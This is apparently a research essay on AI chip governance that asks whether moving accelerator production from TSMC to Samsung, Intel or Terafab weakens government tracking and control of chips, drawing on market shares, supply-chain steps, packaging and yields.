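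TSMC's own power is a smaller version of the same problem. Lutnick pressed the company to run Intel's factories, and Taiwanese officials asked it to help at his urging. TSMC agreed to invest more in the United States but, Mickle reports, "wanted nothing to do with Intel". A government that wanted costly oversight functions in every chip would have to negotiate with the same company, and the government would be in a stronger position if TSMC's customers could use other foundries.

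A second foundry would protect control only if governments had the same arrangements there before the crisis. Even then, resilience could make it harder to slow AI development. Thompson wants competition because it would produce many more chips, but governments would then have more chips to track. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), a research agenda, mentions a rumour that TSMC's reluctance to risk its own money is a key limit on chip production. It asks how many more chips the company could make with a $1 trillion government contract, because a country that broke an agreement to halt AI development might offer one. The caution that Thompson wants to overcome would be useful to a government trying to enforce such a halt.

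## The case that control survives a second and third foundry

When a customer moves an order for an AI processor from TSMC to Samsung or Intel, the accelerator usually still needs high-bandwidth memory, advanced packaging and a fab equipped with ASML's machines, and it still ends up in a data centre. The argument is that governments therefore lose little control, because they can regulate one of the other production steps or oversee the finished chips. This case has to be pieced together from several works, most of which are about other questions.

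### Steps in series

Akimitsu states the principle behind the production argument, which is that whoever controls an input nobody else can supply also controls everything that requires it. *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation*, citing the OECD, explains that making a chip can take more than a thousand process steps and as many as 500 specialised chemicals, so losing just one input can halt production. Koopmanschap and Barten rely on the same logic when they argue that governments could halt production at several steps. None of these works states that governments could still do so after orders moved to Samsung or Intel, which is an inference from their arguments.

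To take invented numbers, suppose suppliers outside governments' control could provide processors for a million accelerators a year, packaging for 300,000 and memory for none. They couldn't complete any accelerators. With memory for 50,000, they could complete at most 50,000, because the scarcest input sets the limit. Another uncontrolled foundry would increase the number of processors but not the number of accelerators they could complete. Samsung and Intel wouldn't add to the uncontrolled supply of processors as long as their governments cooperated.

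The table lists the main steps with Akimitsu's market shares, except that the share for processors is an estimate by Epoch AI.

| Step | Leading suppliers | Does moving an order to Samsung or Intel add a supplier? |
|---|---|---|
| Chip-design software | 3, with 74% of the market | No |
| EUV lithography machines | 1 (ASML), with 100% | No |
| Chipmaking machines of all kinds | 5, with 70% | No |
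| Silicon wafers | 5, with 90% | No |
| Fabrication of advanced processors | 1 (TSMC), with about 90% | Yes |
| High-bandwidth memory | 3, with nearly 100% | No |
| Advanced packaging | 1 (TSMC), with about 90% | Only if the packaging moves too |

The argument requires a step in chip production at which governments could stop every supplier. Only lithography and memory come close. Akimitsu counts the three big memory makers as the whole market, but China's CXMT has also begun to make high-bandwidth memory.

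Control over lithography works more slowly than control over memory, because existing fabs can keep running without new ASML machines. Every accelerator uses new memory stacks, so a memory embargo would stop production once stocks ran out. But governments already have lithography controls in force, and *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* classes them as usable now.

Fabs may also be a poor place to look for AI chips. Epoch AI estimates that the four largest American designers of AI chips used over 90% of the world's CoWoS packaging and high-bandwidth memory in 2025, but only about 12% of its advanced processor wafers. Much of the remaining wafer supply went to phones, PCs and networking equipment. An inspector in a memory or packaging plant would therefore see almost nothing but AI components, while one in a fab would have to pick them out from about seven times as many other wafers.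 Epoch AI presents these figures as evidence about shortages, but they also suggest that foundry diversification affects the step at which AI chips were already hardest to identify.

Barnett agrees that memory and lithography have few suppliers but still worries about tracking chips from more sources. These positions can both be right because they concern different tasks. A government can stop production by controlling every supplier of one necessary step. It needs records from every fab to count chips, although memory sales would provide a useful check on those records. To add an oversight function, it needs influence over the companies that design and print the processor. A memory maker can't put a circuit into someone else's chip, though a government could forbid it to sell memory for processors that lack the circuit.

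The people who want the strictest controls would apply them at several steps of the supply chain. Scher and colleagues suggest monitoring memory production, processor fabrication, packaging, testing and server assembly, as well as EUV machines.

### How a controlled step can fail

The Chinese company Huawei relies mainly on a domestic foundry, SMIC, but export controls on memory still constrain it. Epoch AI finds that a shortage of high-bandwidth memory limits Huawei's output. It estimates that Huawei will make 1.5 million Ascend AI chips in 2026, with as much computing power as 880,000 of Nvidia's H100s. That is less than 4% of what Nvidia will ship. Part of the gap comes from weaker processors, since export controls also keep EUV machines from SMIC.

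But those controls have leaked badly. Epoch AI estimates that only 240,000 of the 1.5 million chips use high-bandwidth memory made in China. About 750,000 use a slower kind of memory, 430,000 use foreign high-bandwidth memory that Huawei stockpiled or smuggled earlier, and 80,000 use newly smuggled high-bandwidth memory.

Much of the stockpile came from Samsung while it was still free to sell to China. The United States announced new restrictions on memory exports to China in December 2024. According to SemiAnalysis figures reported by The Decoder, Samsung shipped 7 million stacks in the month before the restrictions took effect, and it supplied 11.4 million of the 13 million that China accumulated. Having only three suppliers helps governments control memory only if they can restrict all three before the stock ships. Diversification towards Samsung could make this harder. If Samsung made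 both an accelerator's processor and its memory, control over two steps that separate companies often perform today would depend on one company, and mainly on the South Korean government.

Stockpiling then delayed the effect of the controls. Epoch AI expects the stockpiled foreign memory stacks to run out in 2026, about two years after the restrictions began. Huawei had also stockpiled processors. A teardown of its leading 2025 chip found dies from TSMC beside memory from Samsung and SK Hynix, so the company had got round the controls on both processors and memory. A buyer that stockpiles every restricted part can keep producing until the first one runs out, and governments that announce controls in advance give it time to stockpile.

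A weaker substitute can also be good enough. The Ascend 950PR, the chip with the slower memory, moves data at half the speed of its predecessor, but Huawei designed it for the stage of inference in which a model processes its input. That stage depends less on memory speed than the stage in which the model generates its answer.

Nvidia's Groq LP30 inference chip is a second example. It holds data in 500 megabytes of memory on the processor itself. LongPort's *SemiAnalysis GTC Deep Dive* reports that the chip needs neither high-bandwidth memory nor advanced packaging, and that Samsung makes it on a 4nm process. The order placed with Samsung therefore bypassed two of the other steps as well. SamMobile (2026) reported in August that the chip was in full-scale production.

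Groq's substitute limits the size of the model a chip can serve, according to a Reuters report relayed by TrendForce. Nvidia puts 256 of the chips in a rack, for a total of 128 gigabytes of this memory. A single Nvidia B300 accelerator has 288 gigabytes of high-bandwidth memory, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026). Nvidia uses the Groq chips within its larger Vera Rubin platform, so they are not a general replacement for ordinary accelerators. But a registry that counted AI chips by their memory stacks, or at the packaging plant, would not count any of the Groq chips.

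How much these leaks matter depends on what a government wants. If the aim is to keep China's computing power well below America's, holding Huawei under 4% of Nvidia's output is a success. A treaty that has to account for every chip would need far tighter control. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues requires monitoring for anything above 16 H100s, and Huawei's output for 2026 is about 55,000 times that threshold.

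### Overseeing finished chips and data centres

The other argument for this view is that governments should oversee chips where people use them. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six ways to check how an organisation uses thousands of AI chips over several months. Three are technical, and the other three rely on people, through whistleblowing, staff interviews and national intelligence work.

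1. Security features inside the chips could log what they do.
2. Network taps could intercept the data that chips exchange, so that verifiers can compare it with the work the operator declared.
3. Sensors could measure power use and other physical signals. Verifiers would rerun some of the declared work on separate, secured computers, then check that all the declared work adds up to the activity the sensors recorded.

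Inspectors could fit some taps and sensors to existing chips, whichever foundry made them. This implies that the number of foundries matters less, though Baker and colleagues don't say so. They also expect that states could get around all three technical methods until researchers make substantial progress.

A bill before the US Congress, the Chip Security Act, would also regulate chips after manufacture. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the version that a House committee passed in March. That version would require exported AI chips to have a way to show whether they have been illegally diverted, such as location checks or audits at the buyer's site. The quoted requirement applies to the exported product, regardless of who manufactured it. Congress is negotiating the bill as part of the annual defence bill.

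Neither approach works on chips that inspectors can't find. Tavenner's *Should We Track AI Chips?* cites an estimate that smugglers took more than 450,000 advanced AI chips into China in 2024 and 2025. Baker and colleagues accept that verifiers would also have to establish that nobody has a hidden data centre or a large, scattered collection of chips.

Scher and Thiergart compare looking for data centres with tracking chips from production. They recommend doing both, but would rely mainly on tracking chips for international agreements.

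Their main reason is that a government could hide the data centres. It could split a training run that needs 100,000 H100s among 20 sites with 5,000 each. Even if this raised the cost by 30%, a state that wanted to break an agreement could afford it. Each site would draw about 6 megawatts, roughly as much as 5,500 American homes. Koopmanschap and Barten find that satellites can reliably detect data centres only above about 10 megawatts, or 10,000 H100s, where the cooling equipment becomes distinctive. One image classifier they cite found every site above that size in its sample and missed all four below it. The computing power that chips deliver per watt also grows about 1.6-fold each year. If that continued for five years, a site with the computing power of 10,000 H100s would need only about 1 megawatt.

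Looking for data centres would also mean inspecting many buildings unrelated to AI. Scher and Thiergart cite an estimate that over 80% of data-centre power goes to uses other than AI. Some of these buildings house classified government networks, and few governments would let foreign inspectors in. Chips are closer to what an agreement would regulate than buildings are, and they come from a small number of fabs.

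Scher and Thiergart think monitoring data centres may be enough within one country. A company is less able than a state to hide a large site, and its employees can report it. They also say detection might work internationally if only sites with more than about 50,000 chips mattered. The number of foundries would make little difference in either case.

Koopmanschap and Barten prefer tracking for a stricter international agreement, which makes the foundries important again. They point out that governments that tracked every new chip would need to search for hidden data centres only once, when the agreement began. One untracked foundry would undermine this, because its chips could supply new hidden sites, unless inspectors caught them at a later step such as packaging.

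### Questions that divide the three views

People who hold the three views would answer these questions differently:

1. How much AI chip production has actually left TSMC, and how much is still only planned or under negotiation?
2. Do accelerators with processors from Samsung or Intel still go through TSMC's packaging plants, or is packaging spreading to other companies too?
3. Can any foundry, including a Chinese one, produce competitive AI chips in volume without ASML's machines and memory from the three leading suppliers?
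4. Which governments can give binding orders to TSMC, Samsung and Intel, and would those governments act together?
5. Could inspectors combine records from several foundries and packaging companies well enough to notice missing chips?
6. Could governments get equally secure oversight functions into chips that different foundries make on different processes?

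## How much AI chip production has left TSMC

Very little AI chip production has left TSMC so far. TSMC took 72.5% of the world's foundry revenue in the second quarter of 2026, according to *Global Foundry Revenue Approaches US$53.49 Billion in 2Q26* (2026), a quarterly ranking by the Taiwanese market researcher TrendForce. Samsung came second with 5.9%, and the Chinese foundry SMIC third with 5.4%. TSMC's share was a record, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's market share hits record 72.5% in Q2* (2026).

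TSMC's lead over Samsung has grown for two years. Counterpoint Research, which publishes a similar ranking, puts TSMC's share at 65% in the second quarter of 2024, 71% a year later and 73% in 2026. Samsung's share fell from 10% to 8% and then to about 7%. TrendForce's figures show a steeper fall for Samsung, from 11.5% in the second quarter of 2024 (Taipei Times, 2024). Unlike TrendForce, Counterpoint counts the chips that Samsung's foundry makes for the company's own design division.

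Samsung's foundry sales have barely changed while the market has grown. Its foundry revenue was $3.18 billion in the third quarter of 2025, according to Evertiq's *AI demand lifts top foundries' Q4 revenue, Samsung gains share* (2026), and $3.26 billion three quarters later. Over the same period, TSMC's quarterly revenue rose from $33.1 billion to $40.2 billion, an increase of more than twice Samsung's quarterly foundry revenue.

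TSMC's later results suggest that the gap has widened further. Zhang reports that its third-quarter revenue was NT$1.494 trillion, more than 50% above a year earlier. TSMC expects fourth-quarter revenue of $52.3 billion to $54.3 billion, according to DIGITIMES's *議題精選：台積電3Q26法說* (2026). The ten largest foundries, including TSMC, had about that much combined revenue in the second quarter.

TSMC's share could hold steady or even rise while Samsung and Intel start producing AI chips in quantity. The investment bank Piper Sandler says that TSMC's capacity is sold out through 2028, according to TechSpot's *Amazon, Apple, AMD, Google, Tesla, Microsoft, Nvidia, and Qualcomm are all reportedly* (2026). Customers who can't get enough wafers from TSMC may order the rest elsewhere, and TSMC would still sell everything it makes. A government that wanted to account for every chip would care more about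 how many came from outside TSMC than about TSMC's share.

### What revenue shares leave out

These rankings cover every kind of chip. TrendForce (2025) attributed TSMC's growth in the third quarter of 2025 to Apple's stockpiling of processors for new iPhones and to Nvidia's Blackwell accelerators. SMIC's growth in the second quarter of 2026 came largely from parts for PCs and notebooks. If Apple moved all its phone processors to Samsung, Samsung's share would jump even if no AI accelerator production moved.

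Epoch AI estimates that the four largest American designers of AI chips use only about 12% of the world's advanced processor wafers. These companies could therefore move a large part of their production to a new foundry and change foundries' overall shares by only a few points.

A foundry's "AI" orders may not be for processors. TrendForce says that Samsung's new advanced orders include base dies, the logic chips at the bottom of high-bandwidth memory stacks. These stacks usually sit beside processors that TSMC made. Such orders make AI hardware more dependent on Samsung without moving any processor production away from TSMC.

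Revenue also depends on prices. *Foundry 2.0*, an analysis for the research firm IDC (Zeng, 2026), reports that TSMC has raised its wafer prices by more than 5%. If TSMC raised every price by 5% and its rivals raised none, its revenue share would rise from 72.5% to about 73.5% with no change in anyone's orders, though Samsung has in fact raised prices too. Quarterly changes of about a point are therefore weak evidence of where customers are placing orders.

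Intel is missing from the top ten because the ranking counts only work for other companies. Its manufacturing division, Intel Foundry, had revenue of $6.7 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to Xinhua's *Intel Q3 revenue rises 21 pct, net income falls 18 pct* (2026). That is about twice the second-quarter revenue of Samsung's foundry, but it includes sales to Intel's other divisions, which buy most of what the fabs make. Intel could in principle give some of this capacity to outside customers without building anything, but it has little to spare at the moment, since its chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, says making more of Intel's own server processors is an immediate priority.

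TSMC's share depends heavily on how the market is defined. Zeng expects it to reach 44% in 2026 under a wide definition that includes companies making non-memory chips for themselves. Semafor's *Musk pressures chipmakers to speed up $25B factory* (2026) uses a much narrower category and says that TSMC makes 90% of the world's most advanced chips.

The 90% figure is the most relevant to AI, but it is getting old, as versions of it have circulated since about 2020. TechInsights' *McClean Report May 2026* (2026) notes that Intel and Samsung both had products from 2nm-class processes on the market in the first quarter of 2026, before TSMC did. These were Intel's Panther Lake laptop processor and Samsung's Exynos 2600 phone processor. TSMC has probably lost some of its share of the most advanced chips as a result, though not of AI accelerators.

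There are no published figures for each foundry's share of accelerator production alone. SMIC is probably the largest maker of data-centre AI processors after TSMC because it makes Huawei's chips, even though Huawei's output is small compared with Nvidia's. That would put SMIC ahead of both companies that Western customers are considering.

### How much a small fab could make

TSMC's rivals are far behind in wafer capacity, but they could add enough to matter before they catch up. According to Zeng, TSMC has raised its target for 3nm production alone to 165,000 wafers a month. Piper Sandler thinks Intel could use part of the proceeds from a recent $20 billion share sale to equip a fab for 14A, the process that follows 18A. The fab would start 20,000 wafers a month, about an eighth of TSMC's 3nm target, and its tools would cost about $10 billion.

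But Intel could make a large number of AI accelerators from 20,000 wafers a month if it used them only for AI. If each wafer had room for 70 of the largest dies that a lithography machine can print, and 40% of them worked, the fab would produce 28 good dies per wafer, or about 6.7 million a year. That would be enough for 3.4 million accelerators with two dies each. The world had about 20 million frontier AI chips by the count that Koopmanschap and Barten cite.

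The yield in this calculation is invented, and no customer would get the fab's entire capacity. Shortages of memory or packaging might also limit production first. Still, the calculation shows that a foundry with a small share of the world's wafer production could supply a large share of the world's AI chips. A regulator who waited for Samsung or Intel to reach, say, 20% of foundry revenue before setting up inspections could miss millions of accelerators.

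### The concentration index

TrendForce's shares also give foundries a score on the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index, the sum of squared percentage shares. The fourth-largest foundry is Taiwan's UMC, with 3.9%. For the top four in the second quarter of 2026, the index is:

72.5² + 5.9² + 5.4² + 3.9² ≈ 5,340

TSMC accounts for 5,256 of this. The other six companies in the top ten would add fewer than 20 points between them.

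Now suppose that customers moved ten percentage points of the market from TSMC to Samsung:

62.5² + 15.9² + 5.4² + 3.9² ≈ 4,200

For this to happen, Samsung's quarterly foundry revenue would have to rise from $3.3 billion to about $8.8 billion. Even then, the index would be more than twice the 1,800 threshold for a highly concentrated market.

No division of orders among TSMC, Samsung and Intel could bring the index below 1,800 unless other foundries also grew. TSMC and Samsung together have 78.4% of the market. Even if they split that share equally with Intel, each of the three would have about 26%, and the index would be about 2,100.

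Barnett, who wants few producers so that inspectors can watch them, might find that result reassuring, because three large companies are still a small number. The index would reflect little of the improvement that matters to someone worried about a blockade of Taiwan. In the equal split, almost three-quarters of foundry revenue would go to companies other than TSMC, though some of them also have their fabs in Taiwan.

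### Which orders have moved

News reports often treat very different commitments as orders. A customer can evaluate a process for a year or more without promising to buy anything. After signing a contract, it still has to finish the design, tape it out and get through risk production before it receives chips in volume. The table sorts the reported moves by the stage each had reached by the beginning of December 2026.

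| Customer and product | Foundry and process | Stage |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia, Groq LP30 inference chip | Samsung, 4nm | Volume production |
| Tesla, AI5 | Samsung, alongside TSMC | Taped out |
| Tesla, AI6 | Samsung | Signed |
| Unnamed customer | Intel, 18A-P | Signed |
| Socionext, new chips | Intel, 18A-P | Announced, in development |
| OpenAI, a next-generation chip | Samsung | Joint work announced, contract unclear |
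| Anthropic, a chip of its own | Samsung | Reported talks |
| Apple, Mac processors | Intel, 18A-P | Unconfirmed reports |
| Amazon, Apple, AMD, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia, Qualcomm and Tesla | Intel, 14A | Reported evaluation |

The table covers only wafers, so it leaves out orders for Intel's EMIB packaging.

Only the first row describes a data-centre AI chip in volume production, and the Groq LP30 merely supplements Nvidia's general-purpose accelerators, which TSMC still makes.

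Tesla's chips are further along than most, but Tesla designs them mainly for cars and robots. Reports differ on who makes the AI5. AutoConnectedCar's *Intel to Make Terafab Chips for Tesla, SpaceX & xAI* (2026) lists TSMC as its maker and Samsung as the maker of the later AI6, while Wccftech's *Elon Musk Tells TSMC's CEO That Terafab Wouldn't Exist* describes an AI5 newly made at Samsung's Korean fabs and names both companies as Tesla's suppliers. If both companies make it, the AI5 is the clearest case of second-sourcing in the table.

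OpenAI's plans matter more for data centres, but they are vague. At a press conference in Seoul in September 2026, Harrison Kim, who runs OpenAI's Korean business, mentioned "joint production and research" with Samsung on OpenAI's next-generation chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says its next-generation processors could be made at Samsung*. OpenAI did not say whether Samsung would become a second source for Jalapeño or make a different processor. A different processor would probably be easier, since OpenAI could design it for Samsung's process from the start. Anthropic's reported talks with Samsung, from July, are at an even earlier stage.

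Intel's most important announcement came in November, when Tan said the company had just signed its first outside customer for 18A (Stan, 2026, *Intel signs its first outside 18A customer*). Intel's chief technology officer later specified that the customer would use 18A-P, an improved version of the process. Intel named neither the customer nor the product, so the chip may have nothing to do with AI. It also did not explain how this deal differed from one in August, when the Japanese chip designer Socionext said it would use 18A-P. The process entered risk production in June, but the new customer's chip may not have reached that stage.

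The eight companies evaluating Intel's 14A process include the designers of nearly all the leading American accelerators, so orders from them would change the market. But Piper Sandler's note is only a second-hand account of their interest, and none has announced a commitment. Intel plans early risk production for 2028, so accelerators made on 14A would be unlikely to reach data centres in large numbers before 2029.

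### Whether Intel stays in the race

Intel may never build much 14A capacity. Tan has warned that without a significant outside customer, 14A and the processes after it might not be worth developing. Piper Sandler thinks Intel needs that customer by early 2027. But customers want evidence that Intel will still be a reliable supplier in 2030 before they place orders, and Intel wants those orders before it pays for the fabs.

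Intel Foundry's finances have improved. Its operating loss in 2025 was $10.3 billion, or about $2.6 billion a quarter, according to AutoConnectedCar. Hsiao (2026) reports in *Intel slashes 18A costs by 40% as foundry posts US$1.9 billion loss* that the foundry lost $1.9 billion in the third quarter of 2026, and that Intel said it had cut 18A costs by 40%. Hsiao adds that the foundry's work for outside customers was still unfinished.

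If Intel gave up leading-edge manufacturing, it would buy more from TSMC than it already does. According to The Next Platform's *Fixing Intel Foundry Is Like Stopping Tripping Down the Stairs* (2025), Intel appeared prepared to have TSMC make the cores of its future processors. The market would then have two leading-edge foundries outside China instead of three. Intel's signed customer for 18A-P makes this less likely, but Tan's condition concerns 14A, a later process.

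Some AI chip designers have moved towards TSMC. FuriosaAI, a South Korean start-up, used Samsung for its first chip and TSMC for its second, which it presented in August 2024. Because a Korean company had obvious reasons to stay with Samsung, the switch is some evidence of how customers compared the two foundries at the time. It is weaker evidence about 2026, when a customer may be unable to get enough TSMC capacity at any price.

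### Terafab

Elon Musk has proposed a more radical alternative to TSMC. His companies Tesla, SpaceX and xAI plan to build Terafab, a chip complex in Texas, to supply all three. Musk presented it as a way to stop depending on outside suppliers. Semafor put the cost at $25 billion in April 2026, while *Inside Terafab* (Yu, 2026) called it a $16.8 billion bet in August.

As Terafab has advanced, it has moved towards the established chipmakers. Intel joined in April. Musk then told investors that Terafab would use Intel's 14A process, which he expected to be fairly mature by the time the plant reached large volumes (Tom's Hardware, *Elon Musk says Terafab will use Intel's 14A process technology*). In October he confirmed that he was also talking to TSMC (Shilov 2026, *Elon Musk confirms discussions with TSMC about Terafab chipmaking collaboration*). TSMC's Wei confirmed the talks on 15 October,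 but said that TSMC would have to operate the fab (Duprey 2026, *Taiwan Semiconductor Wants In on SpaceX's Terafab*).

Wei's condition would substantially change Musk's proposal for Terafab. The plant would be reserved for Musk's companies, but TSMC would run it, much as it runs its fabs in Arizona, so TSMC would be expanding abroad again and there would be no new producer. If SpaceX instead ran the plant with Intel's technology, SpaceX would become a new maker of advanced chips, with no experience of making them, and would use all its output itself. A regulator would easily notice a plant of this size in Texas, but would have no sales to outside customers to compare with the production records.

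If construction of either version began at the end of 2026, the fab would reach full output between the end of 2029 and the end of 2031, based on Wei's timetable for a new fab.

### Why a second source takes years

If OpenAI wanted both Samsung and TSMC to make Jalapeño, it could keep the architecture and most of the code describing the chip's logic, but it would have to redo almost every later step for Samsung.

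Engineers build a chip's logic from standard cells, small ready-made circuits that each perform one simple operation. Each foundry has its own library of cells, with different sizes, speeds and power needs. Software arranges the cells and draws the wires between them according to the foundry's design rules, such as the minimum gap between two wires. A layout that follows TSMC's rules will break Samsung's in many places, so engineers have to produce a new one for Samsung.

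The circuits that exchange data with memory or with other chips are harder to convert, because they handle very fast electrical signals and specialists tune them to one process. OpenAI and Broadcom would have to license versions that already worked on Samsung's process or develop their own. A move to Intel would require an additional change, because its 18A process brings power in through the back of the wafer, while TSMC's 3nm processes bring it in through the front along with the signals.

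The team would then have to verify the new layout, checking that signals arrive on time, that no part of the chip overheats or runs short of power, and that the circuit still does what the original code specifies. After tape-out, Samsung would make a new set of the patterned plates used in lithography and print the first wafers. If the chips had a serious fault, the team would correct the design and wait for new wafers. Finally, the team would qualify the product by running samples under heat and electrical stress to see how long they last, and by repeating the tests with memory and packaging attached.

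Jalapeño took about sixteen months to design, even by the longer count, which is less time than Wei allows for building a fab. It is a counterexample to a claim by SemiWiki, an industry blog, that designing a complex AI chip on a leading process takes longer than building the fab. A second version should need less design work than the first, because the architecture would already exist. But OpenAI's fast schedule relied on a process that Broadcom and TSMC knew well, and after tape-out a chip must still be tested, qualified and brought to full volume. If a company began converting a design at the end of 2026, having large numbers of chips in 2028 would be a good result.

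Second-sourcing suits only the largest customers because it means paying for this work twice. They also have to check that their software performs acceptably on both versions of the chip. It makes sense for a developer that wants more chips than one foundry can supply, which is how Tom's Hardware interprets OpenAI's interest in Samsung. A smaller customer would do better to choose one foundry for each generation. Over several years, these choices could still divide AI production among three companies, even if no single chip had two manufacturers.

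### Yields on large chips

A customer also has to know what share of its chips will work, but neither Samsung nor Intel regularly publishes this figure, called the yield, for its newest process. Counterpoint says only that improving the yield of SF2, Samsung's 2nm process, is still the foundry's major target.

Intel has been more positive about 18A, but just as imprecise. In October 2025 its chief financial officer, David Zinsner, called the yields "adequate to address the supply", though still too low for the profit margins Intel wanted. On its second-quarter 2026 results call, Intel (2026) said that 18A yields were ahead of expectations, but nobody outside the company can check this without knowing what it expected. The 40% cut in costs is better evidence of progress, but we can't work out the yield from it, since Intel could have saved money in other ways.

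Even an exact percentage could mislead, because yield depends on die size. In the simplest model, defects fall at random on the wafer and any defect ruins the die it hits. If a fraction *y* of one-square-centimetre dies work, then a fraction *y*ᴬ of dies with an area of *A* square centimetres will work. The largest printable die, about the size of Jalapeño's, is 8.6 square centimetres.

| Yield on a 1 cm² chip | Yield on an 8.6 cm² chip |
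|---|---|
| 90% | 40% |
| 80% | 15% |
| 70% | 5% |
| 60% | 1% |

A process that is usable for phone processors could therefore be impractical for the largest accelerators. Actual yields are better than the model predicts, because designers include spare circuits and switch off damaged ones, and because defects tend to cluster. Designers can also split a processor into several smaller dies, though this complicates packaging. Still, the model explains why Panther Lake and the Exynos 2600, which are made for laptops and phones, are weak evidence that Intel or Samsung could make a chip like Jalapeño economically. It also suggests that the first accelerators to leave TSMC will have small dies or use an older process with fewer defects, as the Groq LP30 does with Samsung's 4nm.

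A customer that can't get enough chips from TSMC might accept a poor yield from a rival foundry, because the alternative may be no extra chips at all. If the customer pays for each wafer, a yield of 20% instead of 40% doubles the cost of each working die, but the accelerator's total cost less than doubles because memory and packaging make up much of it. The longer TSMC stays sold out, the lower the yield at which its rivals can win orders.

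### What would show a real shift

The clearest sign of a shift away from TSMC would be a general-purpose accelerator from Nvidia, Google, Amazon or AMD in volume production at Samsung or Intel. One successful product would show that the foundry could make large dies at an acceptable cost, which would make it less risky for other customers to follow.

Earlier signs would come from the companies' accounts. Intel could report foundry revenue from outside customers' wafer purchases separately from internal sales and packaging. Samsung's advanced-process revenue would be more informative if the company reported processors separately from the base dies in memory stacks. Prepayments would also be stronger evidence than announced partnerships, because a customer that helps pay for lithography machines has much more to lose by backing out. At Intel, the first thing to watch is whether equipment arrives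 at Fab 62, a leading-edge plant whose shell is nearly complete but has not yet been equipped.

The most useful statistic for governments might be the share of high-bandwidth memory used with each foundry's processors, which nobody publishes. The three main memory makers know which customers they supply, and those customers know which foundry made their processors. This measure would exclude phone and laptop chips, and wafer prices wouldn't affect it. Governments would have to count chips without high-bandwidth memory, such as the Groq LP30, separately.

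## Whether advanced packaging is still a single bottleneck

TSMC still packages most of the leading AI accelerators, but packaging is spreading to other companies faster than wafer production is. Microsoft has publicly committed to Intel's packaging, Google has reportedly booked it for millions of chips, and the contractors ASE and Amkor are adding lines. Many of the processors in these packages will still come from TSMC's fabs. A government that watched only TSMC's packaging plants could miss a growing number of accelerators even if TSMC kept all its wafer orders.

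### Why accelerators need it

An AI chip can work only as fast as data reaches it from memory. An ordinary memory module on a circuit board has 64 data lines. One stack of the latest high-bandwidth memory has 2,048 and moves about 40 times as much data, according to Silicon Almanac's *Chips on chips*. The wires on a circuit board are too wide and too far apart to bring that many lines to a processor. OpenAI's Jalapeño has six stacks, so it needs about 12,000 data lines if reports that it uses the latest memory are right.

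Advanced packaging puts the memory less than a tenth of a millimetre from the processor and connects the two with wiring at least ten times as dense. In the classic design, tiny solder bumps attach the processor and memory dies to an interposer, a thin slab of silicon that holds the wiring. The interposer sits on a substrate, a base that spreads the connections far enough apart for a circuit board.

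### How the methods differ

Engineers measure these packages in reticles. One reticle is the largest area that a lithography machine can print in a single exposure, about the size of Jalapeño's main die.

TSMC's CoWoS-S uses a single piece of silicon as its interposer. *Intel's EMIB packaging gains traction* (Shilov, 2026) puts the interposer's maximum size at 3.3 reticles. Large silicon interposers are expensive and warp easily. CoWoS-L, which Nvidia uses for its Blackwell and Rubin accelerators, has an interposer made mostly of organic material, with small silicon bridges where two dies need dense wiring between them.

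Intel's EMIB sets the bridges directly in the substrate, so it needs no interposer. TrendForce's *Advanced Packaging* (2026) concludes that this should make EMIB cheaper than CoWoS if yields are similar. In older versions of EMIB, power has to flow around the bridges. EMIB-T, which Intel designed for large AI chips, carries power through them, as Wccftech's *Intel’s EMIB Hits 90% Yield as Analyst Signals Foundry Breakthrough* explains.

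Samsung's I-Cube method uses either a full silicon interposer or small bridges. There is less evidence about I-Cube than about the other packaging methods. A 2021 version held four memory stacks, but the big American customers looking for an alternative to CoWoS have mostly turned to Intel or OSATs.

| Method | Structure | Largest size | Maturity |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoWoS-S | One silicon interposer | 3.3 reticles | Mature |
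| CoWoS-L | Organic interposer with silicon bridges | 5.5 reticles now, 14 planned for 2028 | Volume production |
| EMIB | Silicon bridges in the substrate | About 6 reticles | Volume production, mainly for Intel's own chips |
| EMIB-T | The same, with power running through the bridges | Over 8 reticles in 2026, over 12 planned for 2028 | Preparing for volume production in 2027 |
| I-Cube | Silicon interposer or bridges | Four memory stacks in the 2021 version | Few known AI customers |

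Intel nominally leads on package size for now. SemiWiki reports that many in the industry believe TSMC lost Google's next TPU because CoWoS could not exceed 9.5 reticles. TSMC responded by announcing the 14-reticle version. But very large packages are difficult even for TSMC. In June 2026 Nvidia reportedly dropped a four-die version of its Rubin Ultra accelerator over manufacturing concerns (Shilov, *Nvidia reportedly cancels quad-die Rubin Ultra GPU in favor of dual-GPU design*, 2026).

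TSMC is well ahead on yield. It says over 98% of its 5.5-reticle packages work. EMIB-T's reported yield is about 90%, but the supply-chain analyst Ming-Chi Kuo cautions in *Ming-Chi Kuo on Intel's EMIB-T packaging for Google TPU v8e (Humufish)* (2026) that this figure comes from validating a technology still in development. Yields in mass production could differ.

The yield gap is expensive because a failed package usually means scrapping its processor and memory too. To get 3 million good packages, a plant with a 90% yield has to start about 3.33 million, while one with a 98% yield needs only 3.06 million. The first plant would scrap about 270,000 more sets of processors and memory. An inspector would also have to check that all the packages reported as scrap had really failed.

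### How much TSMC can package

Analysts measure CoWoS capacity in wafers per month. These wafers contain the interposers on which TSMC mounts the dies, and are separate from the wafers on which it makes the processors.

TSMC doesn't publish its advanced packaging capacity, and estimates vary widely. AsiaAI.FYI's *TSMC's CoWoS Shortage* (2026), an AI-drafted English summary of a Taiwanese news report, gives a middle figure of 130,000 wafers a month for the end of 2026. The industry benchmarks that Epoch AI collected are lower, at 90,000 to 110,000. The Japanese bank Mizuho raised its 2026 forecast from 120,000 to 140,000 around the start of July, according to the Taiwanese site TechNews.

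Figures for later years are less reliable. Chen reports at least 200,000 wafers a month for 2027 in *TSMC CoWoS output reportedly to reach at least 200K wafers in 2027* (2026), but attributes the number to "market chatter". The Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn gives 170,000 in *谁在抢CoWoS？*, and adds that some plans would reach 200,000 by the end of that year. The figure of 260,000 by 2028 comes from the same AI-drafted summary as the 130,000. It would fit the growth since 2022, when capacity was about 10,000.

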